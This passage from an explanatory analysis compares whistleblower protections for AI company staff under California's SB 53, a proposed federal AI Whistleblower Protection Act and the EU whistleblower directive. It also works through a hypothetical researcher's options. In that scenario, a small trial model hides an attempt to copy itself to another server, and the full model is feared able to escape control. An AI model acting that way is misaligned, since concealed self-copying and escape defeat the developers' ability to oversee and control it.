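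SB 53 uses the same burden of proof for retaliation claims as the aviation statute. A judge can also order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would discourage other employees from speaking up. An early order is useful because a researcher who wins after three years may find that the company released the model long ago.

Critics said the law had lost much of its value before it passed. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. An earlier draft had included contractors and unpaid advisers. The criticism of eligibility is fair, because the people who build a model may notice a danger before the safety team does. But the protections are not an illusion for safety staff, who have some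 of the strongest in American whistleblower law.

California's general whistleblower statute protects any employee who reports lawbreaking to the government or to a manager, and SB 53 expressly preserves employees' right to report violations of the act. The act also created new violations to report. A large developer must now publish a safety framework and follow it, must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An engineer on any team can therefore report a company that breaks its own framework. But the company writes the framework, and can weaken it as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

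### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, and five colleagues, three of them Democrats, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors at any company, whatever their job, who report a breach of federal law involving AI, a security weakness that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

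The federal bill would also cover dangers below California's threshold of 50 lives or $1 billion. Bullock and Arnold give the example of an invented company that finds in testing that its new model can plan cyberattacks costing tens of millions of dollars. The company adds weak safeguards, releases the model and misreports the tests. An employee could report this danger under the federal bill, but it might well be too small to report under California law. She could still report the misleading statements under California law if they concerned the company's compliance with its own framework.

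The bill would protect staff who report to regulators, law enforcement agencies, members of Congress, or people inside the company who could deal with the problem. Someone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back and twice her lost pay. The bill would also prevent companies from using contracts, including agreements to settle disputes in private arbitration, to take these rights away.

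Bullock and Arnold support the bill's narrow list of permitted recipients because a broader law might let disgruntled employees pass technical secrets to competitors. They concede that the list excludes the press, and that the bill would probably not protect reports of highly speculative future harms. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants the bill to protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent. It also wants judges to be able to stop retaliation early, as they can under SB 53. Both changes seem reasonable, since a permitted recipient may do nothing.

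The bill has influential supporters but has made little progress. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The House version has been in committee since May 2025 without a vote or a drafting session, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

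The defence bill was the most likely remaining route for the whistleblower text. Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the bill in July for unrelated reasons, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described lawmakers as still negotiating what to add to it. If Congress leaves out the whistleblower text, Grassley's bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 and its sponsors will have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control.

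### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 is a general law that each member state must put into its own legislation. From 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends the directive to reports of breaches of the act. The directive protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, and contracts cannot remove the protection. Once a whistleblower shows that she made a report and then suffered harm at work, the employer must prove that the two were unconnected.

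The directive protects whistleblowers who go public more broadly than the American laws do. A whistleblower is protected if she reported to the authorities and they took no appropriate action, normally within three months, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public.

The EU's whistleblower directive protects only staff who report a breach of the law. The AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control, so a reckless training run might be a breach. In practice, the directive helps people who work in the EU. A researcher in San Francisco could send a report to Brussels, but a European court would have difficulty protecting her job. London, where DeepMind has its headquarters, is also outside the EU.

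### A researcher who objects to a lawful training run

Suppose a researcher in San Francisco works on pretraining at a large, publicly traded AI company that is about to train a model with a new design. In a trial, a much smaller model of that design hid an attempt to copy itself to another server. She thinks there is a 3 per cent chance that the full-sized model will escape the company's control and do more than $1 billion of damage. Her managers have heard her concerns and decided to go ahead. The company has followed its safety framework and told investors about the risk, and no law forbids the run.

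| Law | Does it apply to her? | Would her warning qualify? | Whom could she tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation statute | No | No | Nobody |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Yes | No, because the company has not misled investors | Nobody, on these facts |
| California's general statute | Yes | No, because she is not reporting lawbreaking | Nobody, on these facts |
| SB 53's protection for covered employees | Probably not, because assessing such risks is not her job | Probably, if she were on the safety team | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues |
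| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed | Yes | Probably, if the danger is specific enough and the company's response was inadequate | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers |
| EU directive | Only if she worked in the EU | Only if she had reason to believe that the run breached the AI Act | Company, authorities, and sometimes the public |

As of December 2026, she could lose her job for sending her test results to the attorney general, while a colleague on the safety team would probably be protected for sending the same file. Sayidali and her colleagues list New York as the exception among states that protect only reports of lawbreaking, so she might do better there. The law for defence contractors might also help if her company has a Pentagon contract, but she would have to persuade a court that the law covers a training run unrelated to that contract.

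Even under the federal bill, the company's lawyers would call her estimate of a 3 per cent chance speculative. She would reply that 3 per cent of $1 billion is an expected loss of $30 million, and that she had seen a smaller model do something similar. She would need only a reasonable belief, even if it proved wrong, and the trial gives her evidence for it.

None of the American laws in the table would clearly protect her if she took the results to a newspaper or refused to work on the run. They also do not name outside evaluators as recipients of protected reports, so she could speak to METR only as far as her company's rules allowed.

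A protected report would not necessarily stop the training. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53's rules for large developers, but this example involves no violation, and the act gives him no power to halt a training run.
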